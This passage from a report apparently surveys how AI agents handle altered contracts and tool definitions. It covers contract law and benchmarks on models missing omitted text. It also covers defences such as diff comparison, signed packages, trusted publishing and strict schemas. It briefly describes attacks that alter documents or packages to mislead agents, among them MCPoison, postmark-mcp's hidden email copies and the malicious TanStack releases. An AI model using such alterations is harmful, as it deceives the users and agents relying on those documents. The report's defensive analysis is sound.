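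No court decided that claim. The bank's owner, Oleg Tinkov, wrote on Twitter that Agarkov would get "four years for fraud, not 24 million", and Agarkov told reporters he was leaving the country, as The Moscow Times reported. The two sides then withdrew their claims, and the bank gave Agarkov a debit card with up to 30% cash back on some purchases.

Any explanation of why Agarkov did better than Hand is partly a guess, because the newspaper doesn't give the Russian court's reasoning. The courts applied different countries' laws and had to decide different questions. Dayton-Hudson accused Hand of fraud and asked the court to restore its wording, and Hand had admitted in writing that he wanted to "turn the tables". Tinkoff sued Agarkov over an unpaid debt, and the reports mention accusations of fraud and forgery only later, from Tinkoff's owner on Twitter.

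Hand also wanted to keep the company's money and sue it, while Agarkov's successful defence only spared him about 26,000 rubles in charges, and he still had to repay what he had borrowed. Agarkov's demand for 24 million rubles was bolder, and a court might have treated it more like Hand's lawsuit. The judges may also have had less sympathy for a bank whose fine print contradicted its advertising. So the Agarkov case isn't good evidence that a court will enforce a disguised change once the other side alleges fraud.

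### When software accepts the form

People signed the documents in both of these disputes, but software can also form contracts. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* counts 49 states that have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model text from 1999, and New York has its own law. Under section 14 of the Act, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs did or saw the resulting terms. According to the official commentary, such an agent is a tool, and the necessary intention comes from the way people program and use it.

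A user therefore can't escape a contract just because an AI agent accepted it and nobody read it. But section 14 leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law, so the user could still argue that a buried term was unconscionable or that a disguised change was fraudulent.

The Act also has rules on errors, in section 10, but they don't fit altered forms well. Under one rule, if the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect changes or errors and only one side follows it, that side can avoid the effect of a change the procedure would have caught. Two companies that regularly trade could presumably agree to compare content hashes as their procedure. However, the section covers changes that happen in transmission, such as an order for 100 items that arrives as an order for 1,000, and a party that deliberately sends an altered form has transmitted what it meant to send.

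Another rule protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's program, for example by typing the wrong quantity on a website that gives no chance to correct it. It doesn't cover a mistake by the person's own agent, which the Act mostly leaves to the contract and the general law of mistake.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed the problem more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The model law has no effect in a country until that country enacts it. According to its text and guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result alone does not change whose action it is.

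Under an optional article, the other side can't rely on the system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. According to the guide, a party could use this article to deny that a contract exists or that it contains a particular term. As with section 211(3), the article's application depends partly on what the other side had reason to know.

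Somebody who disguises a change is counting on the user not to expect it, so the condition about the other side's knowledge should be easy to meet. The condition about the user's expectations could be harder to meet. Under the guide, information about how a system works may be relevant to what its user should have expected. If it becomes common knowledge that agents accept familiar-looking documents without checking them, a court might decide that the user should have anticipated the problem.

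Using an AI agent also complicates the argument about trickery in *Hand*. Dayton-Hudson's representative didn't read the new release. A language model that receives the whole document has, in some sense, read every word, so the other side could argue that the change was in plain sight. The user could answer that the form's familiar look was meant to mislead the agent. The negotiators at UNCITRAL considered a rule for deciding what the user of an automated system knew or intended, but left it to judges to decide.

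Inconspicuous links raise a similar problem. Courts ask whether a reasonable person would have noticed a link given its size, colour and position, but a program reading the page's code may find a pale grey link as easily as a bright blue one. It is unclear whether the program's user could still complain about the design.

### Can a program agree to anything?

These laws assume that a contract can exist even if no human considered its terms. Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, argues that the law has no good reason to enforce language model output that is unconnected to anyone's intentions. Toomey criticizes the objective theory of contracts, the traditional view that a contract depends on what people outwardly say and not on what they privately mean.

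In *Agentic...Zombies?*, Hoffman, who co-wrote the study of hidden clauses with Arbel, sets out Toomey's argument. Suppose one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another replies, "You got a deal!" An onlooker would see an agreement, but Toomey argues that the words may mean nothing, like clouds that happen to form a sentence, and that the usual reasons for enforcing promises, such as respect for people's choices, don't apply to models. Toomey concludes that outward signs of agreement matter only as evidence of what people really agreed.

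Toomey does accept contracts in which two people agree in advance to be bound by a model's output. In that case, the law enforces the agreement between the two people.

Hoffman largely agrees with this theory but thinks it leaves out the disputes courts will actually see, in which a person or company authorises an agent to make deals but knows nothing about the particular deal. The electronic transactions laws already attribute such deals to whoever deployed the agent. Suppliers who have shipped goods also need protection. And if "my agent did it" were a good defence, companies would have an incentive to use agents more recklessly.

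Other scholars also doubt that the lack of a human decision matters much. Mik complains in *Artificial intention, unintended contracts* (2025) that legal scholars revive the theory of unintended contracts every couple of years. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that courts have always inferred intent from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. The law firm Jones Walker summarises their view as treating legal intent functionally instead of metaphysically.

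The user can be held responsible even if the program isn't an agent in the legal sense, as an employee acting for an employer is. Mik (2026) reports in *A Warning on Agentic AI* that Deborah DeMott, a leading authority on agency law, regards AI agents as instruments that developers create and users deploy. The British law firm Cripps likewise says in *Artificial Acceptance* that an AI system can't be an agent in the legal sense. It adds that people can be bound by a seller's terms they haven't read, provided they had a fair chance to see them. This leaves open what counts as a fair chance when the seller showed the terms only to a program.

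The view that the user is responsible currently has the stronger legal support, at least in the United States. Toomey's argument is more a reason to change the law, or to interpret it narrowly, than a defence a user could count on today. But the tool theory has a weakness too. Proskauer notes that the official commentary locates intention in both the "programming" and the "use" of a machine, as if the same person did both. With an AI agent, different people usually do. A developer could, for example, design a shopping agent to favour a business partner's products, and the purchases would then reflect the developer's intentions more than the user's.

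Recent rulings suggest that the person behind an AI agent is responsible for what it does, but they don't settle who is bound by an altered form. PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, held in 2026 that the person who directs an agent to enter a password-protected website is responsible for the access. That ruling concerned hacking law, as Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains. A Canadian tribunal came closer to contract law when it made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had promised a customer, contrary to the airline's published policy. Hoffman notes that the airline had called the chatbot a separate legal entity. But in that case the company's own chatbot made the promise, and nobody had altered a document to deceive it.

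### After the agent has accepted

A user who might have had a good defence can lose it by carrying on as normal. Hoffman describes a hypothetical company whose purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend. Because of a configuration error, the agent accepts a clause that makes the company cover certain supplier losses. On Monday, the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices. Under the doctrine of ratification, a company that knowingly takes the benefit of an unauthorised deal approves it, including terms the company never saw. The company could argue that it didn't know about the clause, but a court might answer that it had deliberately avoided finding out.

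The agent's records could become evidence in such a dispute. Hoffman's *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* considers whether courts should look at the reasoning an agent wrote down while making a deal. If the log shows that the agent noticed the new clause and accepted it anyway, the user will find it harder to argue that the form's familiar appearance misled the agent.

Companies can settle some of these questions in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard clauses for businesses that use automated systems. It is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet approved. Consumers are less likely to have such an agreement with every shop their agent visits.

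### Would an agent read the terms?

AI agents could remove the obstacle that Bakos and colleagues identified, since a language model can read a long licence in seconds. If many customers used agents that compared terms, sellers might have to compete on their fine print. In *Pure Imagination*, Lingwall and Hyde explore "anti-adhesive" contracts, in which AI would tailor the terms to each customer on a large scale. They also warn that the legal risk grows as models move from drafting texts for human review to negotiating by themselves.

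All this assumes that the agent opens the terms. In Shan's installation trials, agents almost never opened the evidence of a program's origin. That evidence wasn't a contract, so the result only hints at how agents would treat terms of service.

Researchers could easily adapt the NameDrop experiment to AI agents. They could ask an agent to sign its user up for a service, then record whether it opened the terms and whether it mentioned the clause about the first-born child before accepting. To test the agent's trust in familiar documents, they could let it accept an ordinary version of the terms first, then add the clause in the next update.

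## How can an agent check what changed instead of judging by appearance?

An agent can find out what is new in an updated document by comparing it with the version the user last accepted, if the user kept a copy. Ordinary software can list the differences almost instantly, however familiar the new version looks. Software can also check who published the new version. If the people who write a document put its terms in a strict format, a program can test some of the meaning too.

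### Comparing with a reference copy

A content hash shows only that a document has changed. To find out where, programmers use a comparison tool such as diff. It treats each version as a list of lines and looks for the longest series of lines that appears in the same order in both, even if other lines come between them. It reports the remaining old lines as removed and the remaining new lines as added.

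Suppose a library updates its rules.

| Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|
| Members may borrow five books. | Members may borrow five books. |
| Loans last 21 days. | Loans last 14 days. |
| Late books cost 10p a day. | Late books cost 10p a day. |
| Members may renew a loan twice. | |
| The library closes on Sundays. | The library closes on Sundays. |

Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest series shared by the first i old lines and the first j new lines. If i or j is 0, L(i, j) is 0. If old line i matches new line j, then L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1. Otherwise, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1). Here L(5, 4) = 3, so the program reports 5 − 3 = 2 removed lines and 4 − 3 = 1 added line. Running the same procedure on the words of the changed lines narrows the first difference to "21" and "14".

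The program can't determine whether a shorter loan matters to this user, but a language model can assess that, and it now has only three short lines to consider instead of the whole document. The list also includes the lost right to renew, which someone reading only the new rules would have no reason to think about.

A model given both versions of a document may still miss what was removed. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from GitHub. A simple program could solve the whole test, but the best model had an average F1 score of 71.2 out of 100, and none scored above 40.0 on the code changes.

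Models found added lines much more easily. Three of them scored nearly 99.5 on poems with extra lines and at least 86.2 on code. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the extra lines came from Harry Potter and must have stood out in code. A clause added to deceive the reader would fit in better.

Fu and colleagues suggest that missing text is harder to notice because a model attends to pieces of its input, and a gap gives it nothing to attend to. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on code rose from 35.7 to 64.9. This fits the explanation, although the marker also showed the model where to look. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they could miss a single clause removed from a contract.

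In June 2026, the benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranked 2025 models highest. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about a format for describing AI evaluations, includes a newer run with Claude 4 Sonnet. The table compares Claude 4 Sonnet's F1 scores with those of the two best models in the original test.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
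|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, original prompts | 98.6 | 100 | 44.7 | 81.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, more general prompts | 98.6 | 100 | 23.4 | 74.0 |

The newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, nearly solved two of the three parts. On code, it found more than 92% of the missing lines, but it listed 13 or 26 lines per document, depending on the prompt, when fewer than four were missing. The comparison isn't quite fair to the older models, because after a bad first run with Claude 4 Sonnet, the researchers split the work into batches and repeated the faulty ones. Claude 4 Sonnet is now old, and the strongest current models may do better.

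Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku a similar test that included commercial contracts. This time the added lines were invented clauses in the document's style, and the models still found them more easily than missing lines. Random spaces inside words, like those in a badly scanned document, generally made the models worse at comparing contracts. A moderate number of these spaces did more harm than a space between every two letters. Extra spaces between words made little difference. A comparison program can avoid spacing problems by deleting every space from both texts, but this doesn't fix the misread letters that real scans also contain.

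Models have even more trouble with omissions when there is no original version to compare. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The largest, Qwen2.5 72B, caught 86% of wrongly added answers but restored only 37.5% of deleted ones. It also proposed more than five wrong additions for each list that was already complete. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when models checked medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. The models scored a flawed note below the correct version in 79% to 94% of cases if the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% if something was missing, where guessing would give 50%.

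Asking more specific questions helped in the medical test. A model first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct notes, while another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both still missed most of the omissions. The method resembles the one Corbo describes for contracts, in which a program splits a template into points and checks each one. If two documents are similar enough for an ordinary comparison program, it makes little sense to have a model search for the differences.

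The same division of labour works for editing. In *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026), a model either rewrote a whole configuration file or only named the field to change, with ordinary software making the edit. Rewriting scored from 0.024 to 0.976, depending on the model. Software edits always scored 1.000 when the model had named the right change. *RevGuard* (2026) also protects against changes made between the check and the edit. Its software previews an edit, computes an identifier from the original document, the rules and the proposed text, and blocks the edit if the document has changed since the preview.

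### When a comparison isn't enough

Reformatting can make a line-by-line comparison useless. If the page width changes, every line may break in a different place, and the program will report that the whole document is new. Comparing words solves this, but a clause that has only moved may still appear as one deletion and one addition. *VersionRAG* (2025), which includes tests on successive versions of British statutes, had to leave out trivial changes such as spacing, renumbered footnotes and reformatted citations. But a filter that ignored every changed number would have hidden the library's shorter loans.

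Changes are even harder to find between a text and its translation, since the two share hardly any words. *SwissGov-RSD* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) tested models on 224 sets of related documents, pairing English with German, French or Italian, in which people had marked the differences in meaning. The models did worse on these than on single sentences, artificial examples or texts in one language.

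An agent often has no reference copy to compare against. A new supplier's contract has no earlier version, though a published template may be close enough to be useful. Users also may not have recorded which version they accepted. According to security slides from the Python Software Foundation on Speaker Deck, about 40% to 50% of installations of the compromised LiteLLM package didn't specify an exact version.

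A document's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. If the library's rules said "late fees are as listed on our website", the library could raise the fees without editing the rules. Similarly, in a dependency confusion attack, the package name in the file is unchanged but now leads to someone else's code. So the reference copy has to include the linked documents and packages, and the program has to compare those too. This could be a lot of work for a long contract with many references.

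Even so, this check probably takes the least effort of any in this section, and a user can adopt it without anyone else's cooperation. The main requirement is to store the reference copy where neither the other side nor the agent can alter it.

### Checking where a document came from

A digital signature lets a reader check who approved a file and whether it has changed since. The publisher's software computes the file's content hash and combines it with a secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that hash, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed.

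The difficulty is managing the keys. Publishers have to keep their secret keys safe, and users have to find out which public key belongs to whom. PyPI (2024) reviewed the signatures that developers had uploaded to the registry under an older system and found that many could not be verified.

Package registries now offer a method called trusted publishing, which avoids long-lived keys and passwords. Together with Sigstore, a signing service, it works roughly as follows:

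1. The package's maintainer tells the registry which code repository and which automated build process may publish the package.
2. When the build runs, the service that hosts it issues a short-lived pass naming the repository and the process.
3. The build signs a record of what it made, using a temporary key that Sigstore ties to the same identity. The record also goes into a public log.
4. The registry accepts the package if the pass matches the maintainer's settings. PyPI also checks any signed record before accepting it.
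5. Users can check the record themselves before they install the package.

Many of these records follow SLSA, a security framework for software supply chains. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, an SLSA build record gives the repository, the exact version of the source code, the build process and the date the record entered the log. The log makes forgery harder to hide, because a maintainer can check it for releases they didn't make.

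PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023, and npm made it generally available in July 2025 (GitHub, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*, 2025). By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 PyPI projects used it, and it accounted for more than 20% of the files uploaded that year, according to PyPI (2025). The security vendor Commit checked the 27 most downloaded npm packages and found that about half didn't use it (*Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing*). GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) says that the method covers a large majority of npm publishers, but this means that it supports the build services they use, not that most of them have switched.

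Trusted publishing takes some work to set up. OpenJS Foundation's *publishing securely on npm* reported that maintainers with hundreds of packages had to configure each one by hand, and that a small mistake such as a wrong capital letter could break the build records. It also said that an account could often still publish with an ordinary password-like token, and that the method was not yet ready for critical projects. Maintainers can now configure many packages at once, a feature available since February 2026, according to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026).

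Build records are good at exposing a package that an attacker uploaded with a stolen password, because the attacker can't easily produce a record from the genuine build. They are less useful against look-alike names. An attacker can set up trusted publishing for a package with a misspelt name, and the record will correctly list the attacker's repository, so the user has to know which repository to expect.

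A genuine publisher can also sign a harmful change, as the developer of postmark-mcp could have done. An attacker who takes over the build process gets genuine records too. Commit's *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat* describes two such attacks, in which the records correctly showed where the malicious packages came from. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, all with valid build records. In June, an attacker used a compromised account to make Red Hat's own build process produce and publish malicious versions of 32 packages.

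Registries have therefore added checks between building a package and releasing it. In May 2026, npm introduced staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login step, according to The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (2026). Since September, maintainers can approve such a version only after a malware scan finishes, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). These checks could stop an attacker who controls only the build process, but they wouldn't stop a dishonest maintainer unless the scan recognised the harmful code.

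Packagist, a registry for the programming language PHP, doesn't let anyone change which code a stable version refers to after it is published, and it records deletions in a public log, according to the newsletter *this week in package management* (2026). The ban on changes prevents anyone from replacing the contents of a version users have already accepted, but not from publishing a harmful new version.

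ETDI would add signatures to tool definitions. Gaire and colleagues also recommend signed definitions where feasible, based on the history of npm and PyPI, along with records that let a client verify each tool call. For contracts, knowing the sender may help very little. Dayton-Hudson knew that John Hand had given it the release, and Hand's signature would have been genuine.

In Shan's trials, models almost never checked such evidence unprompted. An installer or harness that checks every signature automatically would be more reliable than an instruction to the agent. But publishers have to supply the signatures first, and a harness that refused every unsigned package would reject much legitimate software.

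### Formats that software can check

If a service reversed its priority scale but left the tool definition unchanged, neither a comparison nor a signature would reveal it. The service could avoid this by replacing the numbers with words. If the only permitted values are "urgent", "high", "normal" and "low", an agent that sends its old "1" gets an error, and nobody has to guess which end is urgent. Putting the unit in a field's name, as in "duration_minutes", helps in the same way, as long as the service rejects names it doesn't recognise.

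Many services accept fields that their schemas don't list. JSON Schema, the language MCP tools use to describe their inputs, allows unlisted fields unless the designer forbids them. Forbidding them would catch an outdated field such as "attendees", but it would also cause errors over harmless differences, such as when a newer program sends an optional field that an older service doesn't list. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for payments and messages, where a silent mistake is hard to undo. Developers may be less willing to accept these errors in services that change every week.

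The service's owner has to adopt the format, although the harness or an intermediary can enforce rules already in the schema. Even a strict format can't guarantee that the service does what its field names suggest. For example, if the owner starts treating "urgent" as "low" without announcing it, every request will still pass validation.

A valid file can also be incomplete. *Croissant Tasks* gives an example from outside security, in which an agent converted research papers into a structured format and a validator checked the files. In one file, the agent left out three settings that appeared within four sentences of each other on page 30 of a 55-page paper. The format had places for all three, and a second attempt captured them. A validator can catch such an omission only if the format requires those fields.

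Contracts could use structured terms too. A supplier might attach a short data sheet to its contract, with entries such as "notice period: 30 days" and "liability limit: £50,000". The user's software could then reject any notice period longer than 60 days without interpreting the prose. The World Wide Web Consortium has published a standard vocabulary for such rules, ODRL, which distinguishes permissions, prohibitions and duties. Software licences already have a simpler standard, the SPDX identifiers.

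These labels are useful only if they match the document. A project can label its licence "MIT" but include a modified text, and a contract's data sheet can list 30 days where clause 14 sets 90. The contract therefore has to specify whether the data sheet or the prose prevails. If the data sheet does, the user's software can rely on it for the terms it covers, but otherwise somebody still has to read clause 14.

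Agreeing on the fields is also difficult. Both sides, or at least the drafter and the makers of the user's software, would have to use the same definitions. A notice period is easy to express as a number, but "reasonable efforts" isn't, and lawyers sometimes leave a term vague on purpose. Structured terms are therefore most promising for the parts of a contract that people already compare as numbers or yes-or-no choices.

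### Which check would have revealed the change?

The table applies the three checks to cases from earlier sections and to the TanStack attack. A "yes" under comparison means the change would have appeared in the list of differences, but somebody would still have had to recognise it as harmful.

| Case | Comparison with the earlier version | Check of origin | Strict format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar field renamed | yes, if the tool definition shows it | no | yes, if the service rejects unknown fields |
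| Priority scale reversed without a new definition | no | no | only if words had replaced the numbers |
| Command changed after approval (MCPoison) | yes | no, if a genuine contributor changed it | no |
| Hidden copies of emails (postmark-mcp) | yes, in the package's code | no | no |
| Malicious TanStack versions | yes, in the packages' code | no | no |
| Package from an unknown registry | no earlier version | yes, if the user has said which source to expect | no |
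| Hand's retyped release | yes | no | no |

Comparison does best here partly because the cases come from a report about altered versions of familiar documents. Origin checks would do better on a list of attacks with stolen passwords. Code is also harder to compare than a contract, since a new version of a package may contain thousands of legitimate changes and a model may miss the harmful line among them. The user can't compare a remote service's code at all, so the agent may have to read back the result.
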